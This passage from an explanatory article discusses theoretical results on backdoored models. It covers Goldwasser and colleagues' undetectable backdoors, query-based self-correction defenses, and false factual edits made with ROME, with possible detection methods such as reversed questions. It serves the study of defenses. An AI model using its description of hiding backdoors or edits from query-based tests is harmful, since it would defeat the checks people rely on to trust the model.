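The other theorems cover correct answers that are close to a linear function or a polynomial, with inputs spread evenly over a convex region. Their methods correct one answer at a time. Suppose the correct rule is 2x + 1 and an attacker has made the model return 100 when x is 1. The defender asks about x = 3 and x = 5 instead, and the model returns 7 and 11. The line through those points gives the correct answer, 3, for x = 1.

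With more input variables, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input being evaluated, repeats this many times and takes the median result. The basic version for linear functions needs no trusted samples to produce its answer, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables. Small errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables for linear functions, and much faster for polynomials of higher degree.

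Goldwasser and colleagues also show that this approach fails when the correct answers follow no pattern, because knowing some of them doesn't help with the others. Querying the supplied model is then no better than collecting more trusted samples, so the defense has no advantage over learning from scratch.

### What the theorems leave open about facts

The 2022 theorems don't show that factual edits are undetectable, and the stronger of the two doesn't apply to transformers. The backdoors in the theorems depend on a secret key, whereas anyone can see a false factual edit by asking about the altered fact, such as where the Hellenic Army has its headquarters. Researchers have also used simple measurements to find traces that ROME leaves in the weights.

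If their assumptions hold, these results rule out a universal test that finds every backdoor by querying a model. Language models are not obviously exempt, since an attacker can build a secret check into their weights too. A 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues, included in Kaneko's survey of earlier work, does this with cryptographic functions.

The 2024 theorems don't show that a defender can remove factual edits, because many facts follow no simple rule. To reverse an edit to such a fact, the defender has to look the fact up. In this respect, these facts resemble the patternless functions for which the defense has no advantage.

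A model may hold the same fact in more than one form, so the comparison isn't exact, and a defender might ask a question in many wordings and take the most common answer. But the self-correction method works only if most of its random queries miss the errors, and a successful edit also changes the answer to most rewordings.

Goldwasser and colleagues make a similar objection to randomized smoothing, a defense that averages a model's answers over inputs close to the given one. An attacker can corrupt all those nearby inputs.

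Reversed questions may be more useful, since ROME changes a fact in only one direction. A model edited to place the Hellenic Army's headquarters in Glasgow might still name the Hellenic Army when asked which army has its headquarters in Athens. A conflict between its answers to the original and reversed questions would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove an edit, because unedited models also give inconsistent answers.

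The 2024 method also differs from reversal in aiming for accurate answers that the attacker couldn't have influenced, even where the original model was wrong.
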